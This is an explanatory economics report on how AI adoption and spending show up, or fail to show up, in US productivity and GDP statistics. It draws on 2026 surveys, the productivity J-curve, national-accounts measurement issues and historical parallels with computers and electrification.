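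*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed study, found that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the change in what each industry contributed to national growth. These findings can both be true because an industry's contribution also depends on its size. If productivity growth rises from 4 to 5 percent a year in an industry that makes up 10 percent of the economy, the increase adds only 0.1 percentage points to national growth. An industry's productivity may also have been growing just as fast long before it adopted AI, in which case it contributes nothing to the recent pickup.

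A small set of industries accounts for most of the productivity gains since 2022, according to the same study. CSIS likewise doubts that the pattern across sectors looks like the effect of a new technology. Concentration alone doesn't rule out AI as the cause, because the heaviest users of AI are also concentrated in certain industries. The case for AI would be weaker if most of the gains came from industries that hardly use it.

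### What executives perceive and what their revenue implies

Researchers can avoid having to separate AI from other causes by asking executives directly about AI's effect, but the accuracy of the answers depends on the executives' judgement. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. Half of the firms had fewer than about 120 employees, and more than half had invested in AI.

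The researchers measured AI's effect on labour productivity in two ways. The first was to ask how much AI had raised it. The second was to ask how AI had changed the firm's revenue and its number of employees, and to combine the answers:

implied gain ≈ change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

For example, if an executive says AI raised revenue by 0.6 percent and reduced employment by 0.2 percent, the implied gain is 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8 percent.

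| Gain in labour productivity due to AI, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Perceived, average of all sectors | 1.8% |
| Implied by revenue, high-skill services and finance | about 0.8% |
| Implied by revenue, other sectors | about 0.4% |

Perceived gains were therefore two to four times as large as those implied by revenue. Baslandze and colleagues think the most likely reason is delay, since a firm may finish a better product in 2025 and sell it in 2026. Quality improvements may also not have raised revenue yet.

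Other explanations are less favourable to AI. Executives may overestimate the effect of a tool they chose to buy, or staff may save time without producing more. It is also possible that a firm produces more but passes the gain on to customers through lower prices. Its revenue would then hardly change although its real output had grown, and the revenue figure would understate AI's benefit.

Revenue can also overstate the benefit to the economy. The implied gains were more closely linked to executives' plans to use AI to develop better products or reach customers more effectively than to plans to cut costs. Some of the extra customers must have come from competitors. If one insurer uses AI to win 1 percent more business and its rivals lose the same amount, its revenue per employee rises while the industry's stays the same.

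Additional equipment explained only a small part of the implied gains at the typical firm, which pays for AI mostly through subscriptions. Most of the gain would therefore count as total factor productivity (TFP) in growth accounting. Baslandze and colleagues call this measure revenue-based TFP because it also includes changes in profit margins and in purchases from suppliers.

An average perceived gain of 1.8 percent is hard to reconcile with the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which about nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on productivity over three years. If nine firms in ten gained nothing, the rest would have to gain about 18 percent on average. Baslandze and colleagues still say that the two surveys broadly agree, since both find small effects so far. Differences in the questions and samples may explain much of the gap. For example, some executives may report "no effect"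 when they think the effect is about 1 percent.

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies have also begun to credit AI for productivity gains when they present their results to investors. Pethokoukis expects businesses to be eager to announce that their AI investments are paying off. That eagerness is a reason to discount such statements, because companies that have spent heavily on AI want their shareholders to think the money was well spent.

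### The productivity J-curve

Gains might appear late partly because revenue is delayed. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a measurement error in a 2021 paper, the productivity J-curve, in which statistics first understate a technology's benefits and later overstate them.

To use a new technology well, a firm must often retrain its staff, organize its data and redesign its work. This effort creates something of lasting value, much as building a machine does. But statisticians count a new machine as output and usually don't count a new way of working. The error has two stages:

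1. While the firm reorganizes, its employees spend hours on work that the statistics do not record as output. Measured productivity falls below its true value.
2. Once the firm has finished, the new way of working helps it produce more. The statistics record the extra output but leave out the unrecorded asset that helped produce it. Measured productivity rises above its true value.

Consider a firm whose staff and equipment cost 100 a year and produce goods worth 100. In year 1 it uses a tenth of these resources to reorganize. The improved way of working then provides services worth 4 a year for three years before it becomes obsolete.

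| Year | Recorded inputs | Goods produced | Unrecorded asset created | Unrecorded services used | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 ÷ 100 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 | (90 + 10) ÷ 100 = 1.00 |
| 2 to 4 | 100 | 104 | 0 | 4 | 104 ÷ 100 = 1.04 | 104 ÷ (100 + 4) = 1.00 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 ÷ 100 = 1.00 | 1.00 |

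Productivity here means output divided by all inputs, as in TFP. Measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, so its graph looks roughly like the letter J. True productivity stays at 1.00 because the example leaves out improvement in the technology itself. If AI also made the firm 2 percent more efficient from year 2, both measured and true productivity would be about 2 percent higher from then on.

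Measured growth is even more misleading than the measured level. It is −10 percent in year 1 and about +16 percent in year 2 (104 ÷ 90), while true growth is zero in both years. So if Brynjolfsson is right that firms began to collect their returns in 2025, some of the measured growth since then makes up for output the statistics missed earlier.

The national curve is much flatter than the curve for one firm because firms start at different times. Suppose a tenth of the economy is in year 1 and three-tenths is in years 2 to 4. The first group lowers measured national productivity by 1.0 percent and the second raises it by 1.2 percent, for a net error of +0.2 percent. AI adoption has spread gradually, so even large measurement errors at individual firms might never cause a visible dip in national productivity.

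### Can a predicted delay be tested?

The J-curve can be made to fit almost any result. Low growth could mean that firms are still reorganizing and the gains will come later, high growth could mean that they have finished, and normal growth could mean that the two effects cancel out. Syverson writes in a paper for the think tank EIG (2026) that past general-purpose technologies did lead to faster productivity growth, but treats it as an open question whether AI will do the same.

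The theory can be tested once it specifies amounts and dates, most directly by measuring the hidden investment. Firms in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues had average revenue of $3.5 billion and expected to spend an average of $8.3 million on AI in 2026, or about 0.24 percent of revenue. For a firm with the median revenue and the median AI budget, the share would be only 0.08 percent. To hold measured productivity 1 percent below its true value, unrecorded work would have to be worth about 1 percent of output, roughly four times the 0.24 percent share. The multiple would be lower if AI spending were compared with value added, which is smaller than revenue. Such a ratio is possible because training and redesign can cost far more than software. Researchers could check by asking firms how many hours their staff spend on this work, and if the hours are very few, hidden investment cannot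 explain much.

Another test is to follow the same firms over several years. If the J-curve holds, firms that reorganized in 2023 should have seen measured productivity dip and then recover, and should now be ahead of similar firms that started in 2025. If early adopters show neither a dip nor a later gain, the J-curve does not describe them. Researchers would have to choose comparison firms carefully, since well-run companies may both adopt AI early and grow faster for other reasons.

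The executives expected the perceived gain to rise from 1.8 percent in 2025 to 3.0 percent in 2026, and the gain implied by revenue to roughly double. If delayed sales explain the 2025 gap between the two measures, revenue should rise to match the gains executives perceived in 2025. If a survey at the end of 2026 again finds implied gains of 0.4 to 0.8 percent, overestimation becomes the more likely explanation.

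National productivity figures can test only large predictions. Suppose quarterly growth rates typically miss the underlying trend by 2.5 points in either direction. The average of *n* quarters then has a standard error of 2.5 ÷ √*n*. For a rise in the trend to stand out, it should be at least twice the standard error, so the number of quarters needed is:

*n* = (2 × 2.5 ÷ rise in trend growth)²

| Rise in trend growth | Quarters needed | Years needed |
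|---|---|---|
| 1.24 points a year | 16 | 4 |
| 1.0 point a year | 25 | 6 |
| 0.3 points a year | 278 | 69 |

These estimated waits are somewhat too long, because a low quarter often follows an unusually high one and the errors partly cancel. Even so, no one could detect a rise of 0.3 points in national totals within a useful time. The recent growth in workers' reported time savings might add about that much.

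Forecasts of AI's effect cover this whole range. Baslandze and colleagues cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who expect AI to add between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year to TFP growth over a decade, and Acemoglu, who expects it to add at most 0.66 percent to TFP in total over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year. If the top of Aghion and Bunel's range is right, the national figures should show a clear rise by about 2030, even if it began only in 2026, but if Acemoglu is right, they will never show one.

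## How spending on AI enters GDP and productivity

The way statisticians record AI spending also affects how soon national figures could show AI's effect. They add some of it to GDP immediately, offset some of it against imports or other firms' output, and leave out free use.

### Four uses of AI in the national accounts

Statisticians usually calculate GDP by adding up final purchases:

GDP = household consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

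The sum leaves out intermediate inputs, the goods and services that firms buy and use up in production, because the price of the finished product already includes their cost. Adding up each firm's value added (its output minus those inputs) should give the same total.

If a household pays $1 for a chatbot subscription from an American company, consumption rises by $1 and GDP rises by $1 less any imported inputs. If the household spends $1 less at the cinema to pay for it, total GDP doesn't change. Output per hour then rises only if the AI company needs fewer hours of work per dollar of sales than the cinema does.

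A firm's purchase of AI is normally an intermediate input. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, illustrate this in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*. In their example, a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and then sells a custom program for $100. The AI company's value added is $25, the software company's is $75, and GDP is $100. If the software company could have written and sold the same program without AI, the purchase adds nothing to GDP and only moves $25 of value added from the software company to the AI company. GDP rises if AI lets the software company write more or better software. That gain appears in the software company's profits, where statisticians cannot separate it from gains with other causes.

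Some business purchases count as final. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a study by Bank of Italy economists, gives examples that include a lab renting computing power to train a model, which is investment in research, and a foreign firm using an American data center, which is an export.

A data center adds its full cost to investment, but statisticians subtract the imported equipment when they calculate GDP. If 70 cents of each dollar buys imported servers, GDP rises by 30 cents. The data center adds to GDP again once it sells services to final users. Growth accounting attributes much of that later output to the extra capital, not to total factor productivity (TFP).

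Free use of a chatbot adds nothing directly to GDP. If an AI lab rents the computing power from a cloud provider, the rent raises the provider's value added and lowers the lab's by the same amount.

| Use of AI worth $1 | Added to GDP at first | Effect on measured output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Household subscription | Up to $1 | Small; depends on what the household stops buying |
| Firm's purchase of model access | $0 | Rises if the firm produces more per hour |
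| Data center, 70% imported | $0.30 | Small at first; later gains count mostly as capital |
| Free chatbot | $0 | Rises only if users produce more per hour of paid work |

### Why the data center boom adds little to GDP

US companies are investing about $600 billion in AI in 2026, or 2 percent of GDP, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate in Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). This investment adds far less to GDP growth, partly because growth depends on the increase in investment rather than its level. Suppose AI investment rises from $400 billion to $600 billion and two-thirds of the increase pays for imports. The remaining $67 billion adds about 0.2 percent to a $30 trillion economy. If investment stays at $600 billion the next year, it adds nothing to growth.

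Early estimates often ignored imports. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports and found that technology investment added about 0.3 percentage points to annualized growth in the first quarter of 2025, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Without that subtraction, the first-quarter figure was over 1 point.

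In a widely quoted analysis from September 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had raised real US activity by $160 billion since 2022, or about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022*). Its analysts started from the $400 billion increase in revenue at US companies that supply AI infrastructure, and subtracted price increases, foreign sales of equipment made abroad, and imported inputs. Official figures included only $45 billion of the $160 billion, or about 0.1 points a year.

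The bank's later estimates of AI's effect on official GDP growth are about as small. Its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year*. In November 2026, the bank put the contribution at about 0.1 percentage points and said it expected the effect to peak around the turn of the year and then fade (方, 2026, *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*). It also expects AI to remain the dominant force in business investment in 2027, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Both forecasts can be right, because high investment adds little to growth once it stops rising quickly.

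Others find a larger effect. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts the contribution to growth in 2025 at 0.4 percentage points as officially measured, and at 0.6 if BEA had fully counted investment in IT equipment. Analysts also disagree about which spending to include. Soto and colleagues, for example, include power facilities in their estimate but acknowledge that some of these serve ordinary factories.

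The latest data show the same offset between investment and imports. The November revision of GDP for the third quarter of 2026 raised the estimates of both investment in computers and software and imports of computers and chips. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that these imports subtracted about as much from measured GDP growth as the investment added.

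Goldman said the $115 billion gap in its 2025 estimate arose because the official accounts treat semiconductors as intermediate inputs, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*. That explanation is incomplete, because the price a data center pays for a server includes the chips inside it, so their value should enter GDP as investment. Statisticians would miss that value only if they misclassified the server, which Carpinelli and colleagues consider possible, or wrongly counted American value as foreign.

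Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) documents an error of the second kind. Nvidia designs chips in the United States, but foreign contractors make them and foreign companies build them into servers. In the paper's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker sells the finished server to an American data center for $50,000.

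| | Correct record | Actual record |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data center | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Nvidia's export | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Import of the server | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

Nvidia's chips are already abroad when Nvidia sells them, so they never pass through American customs and the export goes unrecorded. BEA confirmed that it lacks the data to record such sales. Using Nvidia's profits as a proxy, Epoch AI estimates that about $30 billion a quarter went unrecorded in 2025, and that official GDP growth over the past year was about 0.3 points too low. That error is larger than Goldman's estimate of AI's total contribution to official GDP growth. If Nvidia's profits keep growing at their recent pace, the error could reach almost 2 points a year by the end of 2028.

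The same error makes measured productivity growth too low, because the official figures count the hours Nvidia's designers work but not the full value of what they produce. Correcting it would raise measured US earnings from making AI chips, but would not be evidence that the companies buying AI benefit from it.

Some AI investment displaces other spending. Goldman Sachs economists found that data centers draw workers and equipment away from other construction because profit margins on data centers are more than twice as high. Heavy borrowing for AI has raised other companies' interest rates by only about 0.05 percentage points, and may have reduced their investment by about $10 billion.

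Carpinelli and colleagues expect the services that new data centers sell to add about as much to GDP as the investment did. They calculate that a rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so it pays for itself within about a year if customers rent it all the time. They also assume that a large share of AI services goes to final users, but businesses are Anthropic's main customers, and most of what American businesses buy for their own work is an intermediate input.

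### How large a gain would be visible

The larger question is what firms get from the AI they buy. A simple calculation shows when the national figures could answer it. Suppose American firms spend $100 billion a year on AI in a $30 trillion economy and get $3 of value for each $1:

net gain = $100 billion × (3 − 1) = $200 billion, or about 0.7 percent of GDP

If firms started from almost nothing three years earlier, the gain averages about 0.2 percentage points a year. The calculation makes several assumptions:

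- The $3 is extra output for the economy, and none of it comes from winning customers from competitors.
- The workers, chips and electricity behind each $1 of AI would otherwise have produced something worth $1, so the net gain is $2.
- Statisticians record the extra output fully and without delay.

The spending figure is realistic, since Azhar's estimates of deduplicated revenue imply that American firms and households were spending about $100 billion a year on generative AI by May 2026.

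The table shows the calculation for different values per dollar, then again with nine times the spending. The yearly figures spread each gain evenly over three years.

| Value per $1 spent | Gain at $100 billion | Points a year | Gain at $900 billion | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | −0.2% | −0.1 | −1.5% | −0.5 |
| $1.00 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| $1.50 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| $3.00 | 0.7% | 0.2 | 6% | 2.0 |
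| $5.00 | 1.3% | 0.4 | 12% | 4.0 |

National statistics cannot show whether $100 billion of AI spending was an excellent purchase or a waste of money. If each dollar returned 50 cents, annual productivity growth would be 0.1 percentage points lower, and if it returned $5, growth would be 0.4 points higher. Ordinary revisions to the productivity figures are larger than either effect.

Under the rule of thumb from the discussion of noisy quarterly data, a rise in productivity growth is detectable in three years of data only if it is about 1.4 percentage points a year or more. To produce a rise that large, AI would have to return about $14 per dollar at $100 billion of spending, or about $2.40 per dollar at $900 billion.

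Reports of rapid sales growth and weak productivity data can therefore both be accurate. Suppose AI spending rises from $10 billion to $30 billion to $100 billion in successive years, and always returns $3 per dollar. AI companies' sales at least triple each year, but the total gain is only 0.07 percent of GDP in the first year, 0.2 percent in the second and 0.7 percent in the third. Most of the effect is therefore too recent for many studies to include.

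At recent growth rates, AI spending would soon be too large for its size to explain why gains are hard to see in productivity statistics. Spending would rise ninefold in less than two years at the 35 percent a quarter that Exponential View found, or in a little over three years if it only doubled each year. Firms probably start with the most valuable uses, so later spending may return less, though more capable models could raise the return. If the average return per dollar fell from $3 to $1.50 while spending rose ninefold, the gain would be 1.5 percent of GDP, which would still be hard to see.

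### The value of free tools

The calculation so far leaves out the consumer surplus of people who use AI without paying.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). They multiplied an average value of $98 a month by 82 million users and 12 months. AI companies earned only about $7 billion from these tools in the United States that year. The $97 billion was equal to about 0.33 percent of GDP, according to *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a post on the economics blog sex-drugs-economics.

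Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) describe the method in full in a later paper, *What is Generative AI Worth?* They asked AI users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average value. In March 2026 the average was $124.50 a month. With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. According to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

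A small group of users accounts for much of the total. The median user in March 2026 would have given up AI for a month for about $11, but 12% refused even $500. Counting each of them at $500 adds about $60 to the average, roughly half of it. If their true value were $1,000, the national total would rise to about $255 billion. This is why the researchers consider the $500 cap cautious. But the choice was hypothetical, and people may refuse an imaginary $500 more readily than a real one.

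Adding the whole surplus to GDP would also be wrong. Almost half of the people surveyed used AI for work, and they valued it more than other users did. If AI helps an employee produce more, GDP already includes the extra output, and the employee may receive part of the benefit as higher pay or an easier day. The surplus and the productivity gain then partly measure the same benefit.

The rise from $116 billion to $183 billion equals about 0.2 percent of GDP, so counting all of it would add only about 0.2 percentage points to growth over that year.

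### Prices that fall as quality rises

To measure real output, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If customers spend twice as much on a service while its price halves, real output has quadrupled. When the service also improves, statisticians should count the improvement as a further price cut. This is difficult to do for AI services because models change every few months. BEA currently has no price data specific to AI and uses broader indices, such as one for software publishing.

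In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) built a price index for AI. They grouped the models on OpenRouter by benchmark performance and tracked the monthly price of the cheapest model in each group. Each year, the price per token fell by about 97 percent, to roughly a thirty-fifth of its level a year earlier. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell to about a sixteenth of its level a year earlier (35 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 16).

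Korinek and McKelvey applied this index to spending on inference, the computing that produces answers for users. That spending grew about 2.4-fold in 2025, so real output grew about 39-fold (2.4 × 16). If such gains passed fully into the economy's final output, they would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey present these figures as an upper bound.

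The true effect is almost certainly far lower. A higher benchmark score does not make every answer more useful, and someone who wants a recipe gains little from a model that can also solve physics problems. The index also tracks the cheapest model in each group, while many customers pay more for a different one. A gain of 4 percent of GDP in a single year would be more than twice the total gain, as of mid-2026, implied by workers' own reports of time saved.

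An error in the price index for AI does not change real GDP when firms buy the AI as an intermediate input. Suppose a firm buys 100 units of AI services but statisticians record only 20. They understate the AI company's output by 80 units and its customer's inputs by the same 80, which makes the customer's value added look 80 units too high. The errors cancel in the national total. They can still mislead economists who compare industries, because AI producers look less productive than they are and their customers look more productive. The national figure is wrong only when the mismeasured AI goes to households, governments, foreign buyers or investment.

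Errors in measuring the prices charged by businesses that use AI could matter more. Suppose a law firm needs ten hours to draft a contract and charges $200 an hour. With AI it needs five hours, so the price of a contract falls from $2,000 to $1,000. If statisticians track the price per contract, they find that the firm produced the same number of contracts in half the hours, so its productivity doubled. If they track the hourly rate, which hasn't changed, they conclude that output fell by half along with hours, so measured productivity stays flat. The same error could occur in any service industry that bills for time.

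### Proposals for new accounts

BEA could publish a satellite account for AI, as it already does for tourism and outdoor recreation. A satellite account supplements the main accounts by using their data to add up one part of the economy. BEA would first have to identify the relevant products, but its tables, though detailed, combine AI chips and software with other chips and software. It would need company accounts or commercial data to separate them. New government surveys would take many years, according to *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026).

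A satellite account would measure how much AI the country produces, but not how much it helps buyers. BEA economists Highfill and Samuels have tried to estimate that benefit indirectly, using statistical methods. In their main model, they find that AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but the results become less robust when they change their assumption about when AI became widespread.

Korinek and McKelvey propose a more radical measure that they call AI GDP. They imagine that all data centers and AI research sit on an island. The island imports electricity and human labour, and it exports AI services to the rest of the economy. Its GDP is the value of its services and newly trained models minus those imports:

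| AI GDP of the United States, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| AI services | $164 billion |
| Computing used for training | $110 billion |
| Electricity and labour | −$23 billion |
| Total | about $250 billion |

The measure includes free and internal use because it starts from computing power, not sales. But this also makes it sensitive to uncertain assumptions, including that half of computing power goes to training and that AI services are worth 1.5 times the computing they use. The paper's figure for services in 2025 is well above the $90 billion that, by Azhar's estimate, customers worldwide paid for generative AI in the 12 months to May 2026. Free use and the assumptions may each explain part of the difference. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he wrote the paper in other roles.

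Adjusting AI GDP for quality gives implausible results. In 2023 prices, quality-adjusted AI GDP grew from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, about as much as the American economy produced. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. Korinek and McKelvey intend the series to measure how fast AI capacity is growing, and it makes more sense as a measure of growth than as a sum of money.

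Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which would track consumer surplus alongside GDP. Correcting the Nvidia error would not require a new measure, because international guidelines updated in 2025 already call for recording such sales as exports. However, BEA took five years to adopt the previous update.

### Could the statistics be missing a transformation?

The known omissions from GDP are much too small to hide a large rise in productivity growth. If AI had raised true growth in output per hour from 2 to 10 percent a year, statisticians would have to be missing additional output worth 8 percent of GDP, or $2.4 trillion, every year. The growth in consumer surplus and the missing Nvidia exports together come to about half a percent of GDP.

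Economists had a similar argument about the internet when productivity growth slowed and some suspected that official statistics were missing the value of free digital services. Korinek and McKelvey cite two studies, one by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf and the other by Chad Syverson, which concluded that the omissions were real but too small to explain the slowdown. The size of the slowdown also didn't vary across countries as it would have if the omissions had caused it. Korinek and McKelvey accept these findings and do not claim that errors in measuring AI materially affect headline figures today.

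Their concern is that statisticians could miss more value in the future, because AI could replace human work directly. Better chips and free websites had an effect only through human work and attention, which limited how much value statisticians could miss. As in the law firm example, many industries might cut their prices, and statisticians might record the cuts as lower output.

Such a change would still show up in data that don't depend on price indices. In the law firm, hours worked fall by half even when the productivity gain doesn't appear in the statistics. If AI did the same across the economy, total hours would fall sharply, or the people it freed would produce something else that statisticians could count. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI prices to fall more slowly once AI competes with human wages. AI's growing capacity would then show up more directly in spending and GDP.

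## Whether fast adoption and sales of earlier technologies predicted productivity growth

Several earlier technologies spread or sold quickly before economists could see any effect on productivity. Electric motors and computers eventually brought large gains, while smartphones and social media spread during a long productivity slowdown. Investors in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s lost heavily, although internet use kept growing every year.

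### Computers

In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," as quoted in Reed College's *Case of the Day*. Economists call this mismatch between the spread of computers and measured productivity the Solow paradox.

About 40 percent of businesses in one sample invested in computers in 1977, and more than 80 percent did by the 1990s, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. The share of workers using a computer rose from a quarter in 1987 to a half. Yet Syverson (2016) calculates in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* that US output per hour grew only 1.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1994, compared with 2.7 percent from 1947 to 1973. Growth then rose to 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004.

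In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, Federal Reserve economists Oliner and Sichel (1994) examined how large the puzzle was. They used standard growth accounting to estimate computers' contribution to output growth, multiplying the growth in the stock of computers by the share of business income that comes from computers. They concluded that people had expected too much, because computers were still a small part of the capital stock.

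Because computers lose value so fast, a personal computer in 1997 had to earn about 68 percent of its value in a year: 30 percent to cover depreciation, 34 percent to cover falling prices and 4 percent as a net return. Even so, computer hardware earned only 1.4 percent of business income in the early 1990s. The table uses figures from Oliner and Sichel (2000), *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*. Their other figures imply the 36 percent growth rate.

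| Computer hardware | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the stock, per year | 17% | about 36% |
| Share of business income | 1.4% | about 1.65% |
| Contribution to output growth, per year | 0.24 points | 0.6 points |

Computers' contribution to growth rose mainly because firms started buying them much faster. When Oliner and Sichel also included software, communications equipment and the growing efficiency of computer and chip makers, they attributed about two-thirds of the late-1990s rise in productivity growth to information technology.

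Robert Gordon, another economist, argued instead that the whole improvement in the productivity trend came from making computers, and none from using them. By his figures, output per hour at computer manufacturers grew 35.1 percent a year after 1995, up from 25.1 percent before, while their share of business output rose from 0.9 to 1.5 percent. Together, these changes added about 0.3 percentage points to national productivity growth (0.015 × 35.1 − 0.009 × 25.1), which was all the acceleration he found at first. Revised data raised the acceleration to 0.5 points, so some of it could have come from using computers. The recent gains in the information sector likewise raise the question of whether they come from making AI or from using it.

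Rapid investment in computers was an early sign of the productivity boom but a poor guide to when it would begin. Productivity growth accelerated eight years after Solow made his remark, 14 years after IBM released its personal computer, and about 25 years after the first microprocessors. Part of the difficulty was that real purchases of computers rose much faster than spending on them. Computer prices fell more than 17 percent a year between 1975 and 1996, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. At that pace, equipment of a given quality cost about 2 percent as much in 1996 as in 1975. In early 1997 businesses were still spending only about 1 percent of GDP on computers, according to Left Business Observer.

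The boom was also temporary. According to Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, it raised output per hour to 14 percent above the earlier trend over about eight years, before growth returned to its old rate.

The San Francisco Fed bases its comparison of today with the 1990s partly on the gap between labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP). Labour productivity accelerated more than TFP from about mid-1996, and the two have diverged in the same way in recent years, according to *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026). This is weak evidence of a coming boom, because any surge of investment that gives workers more equipment raises labour productivity more than TFP, whether or not a lasting improvement follows.

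### Electric motors

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David argued that the Solow paradox had happened before, with electricity. Edison and others had working light bulbs by 1879 and power stations by 1881. Two decades later, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* from Faster, Please!

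A steam-powered factory ran a whole production line from one large engine. Its owners stacked the floors around the engine and drove the machines with belts that all ran at the same speed, according to History News Network. Many firms at first used electric motors to turn their existing shafts and belts, which changed little. The large savings came only when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory to suit, according to an online guide to David's paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*. Without heavy overhead shafts, firms could build lighter, single-storey factories, place machines in the order that materials moved, and repair one section without stopping the rest.

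Firms had good reasons to delay electrification. Their steam plants still worked, so new factories appeared first in growing industries such as tobacco and metal products, and elsewhere only as old buildings wore out. Architects and engineers had to learn the new designs one site at a time, and electricity became cheaper only after about 1914. Meanwhile, firms that added motors but kept the old engines as spare capacity had more capital for the same output, which lowered their measured productivity.

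Electric motors supplied half of factory power by about 1920. Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade. David linked roughly half of this acceleration to the growth in electric motor capacity, because TFP growth tended to speed up more in industries that had installed more motors. That comparison is stronger evidence for electricity's effect than timing alone. The rest of the acceleration came from other causes, such as continuous production and changes in shift work.

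A count of electric motors in 1910 would have shown rapid adoption, but it would not have distinguished rebuilt factories from old ones with motors added. AI adoption rates also don't show whether firms have reorganized their work or only added AI to existing processes.

### Smartphones and social media

Syverson lists smartphones, social networks and downloadable media among the technologies that spread fastest after 2004. Many of these services needed broadband, and the share of Americans who had it at home rose from about 12 percent in 2004 to 80 percent in 2015. Productivity grew 1.3 percent a year over the same period, less than half its previous rate.

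The digital sector as a whole was large but did not grow unusually fast. Syverson adds up the value added of computer and electronics makers, computer services, and the information sector, which includes software, telecoms, film and publishing. The total rose from $945 billion in 2004 to about $1.4 trillion in 2015. Its share of GDP barely changed, staying just under 8 percent, partly because these industries include older businesses such as newspapers and landline telephones. The sales of a few fast-growing companies would therefore have overstated the sector's growth.

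If productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. The economists who suspected that statisticians had missed much of this output included Brynjolfsson and Goldman Sachs's Hatzius, who both now take part in the debate over AI. Syverson tested the idea in four ways:

- **Other countries.** Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 countries, all but Spain. If digital services were hiding growth, countries that used or produced more of them should have had larger measured slowdowns. Syverson found no significant relationship with either broadband access or the size of the technology sector.
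- **Value to users.** Most estimates of the consumer surplus from broadband came to between $17 billion and $132 billion a year. The largest estimate counts time spent online as well as money. It values people's income and leisure at $128,400 a person and the internet at 3 percent of that, or about $3,850. For the roughly 220 million people who gained broadband after 2004, the total is $842 billion, less than a third of the gap.
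- **Digital output.** The real value added of the digital industries rose by about $545 billion. To fill the gap, it would have had to rise by about $3.2 trillion, six times as much.
- **Incomes.** If companies paid workers to make products that they gave away, national income should exceed measured output. It did, by about 0.4 percent of GDP. But the difference first appeared in 1998, during the productivity boom, and it came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

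Syverson does not consider any one of these tests decisive. The second, for example, depends on generous assumptions about the value of leisure, although these favour the hypothesis that mismeasurement explains the slowdown. But the tests use different data, and they all indicate that mismeasurement could explain only part of the slowdown.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) corrected the official figures in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* They found large errors in the prices of computers, software and communications equipment. These errors mattered more before 2004, when the United States made more of this equipment, so correcting them makes the slowdown larger. For example, if statisticians missed 0.5 percentage points of growth a year before 2004 and 0.3 points after, the corrected slowdown is 0.2 points larger. Growth also slowed in industries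 whose output is relatively easy to measure, such as manufacturing and retail.

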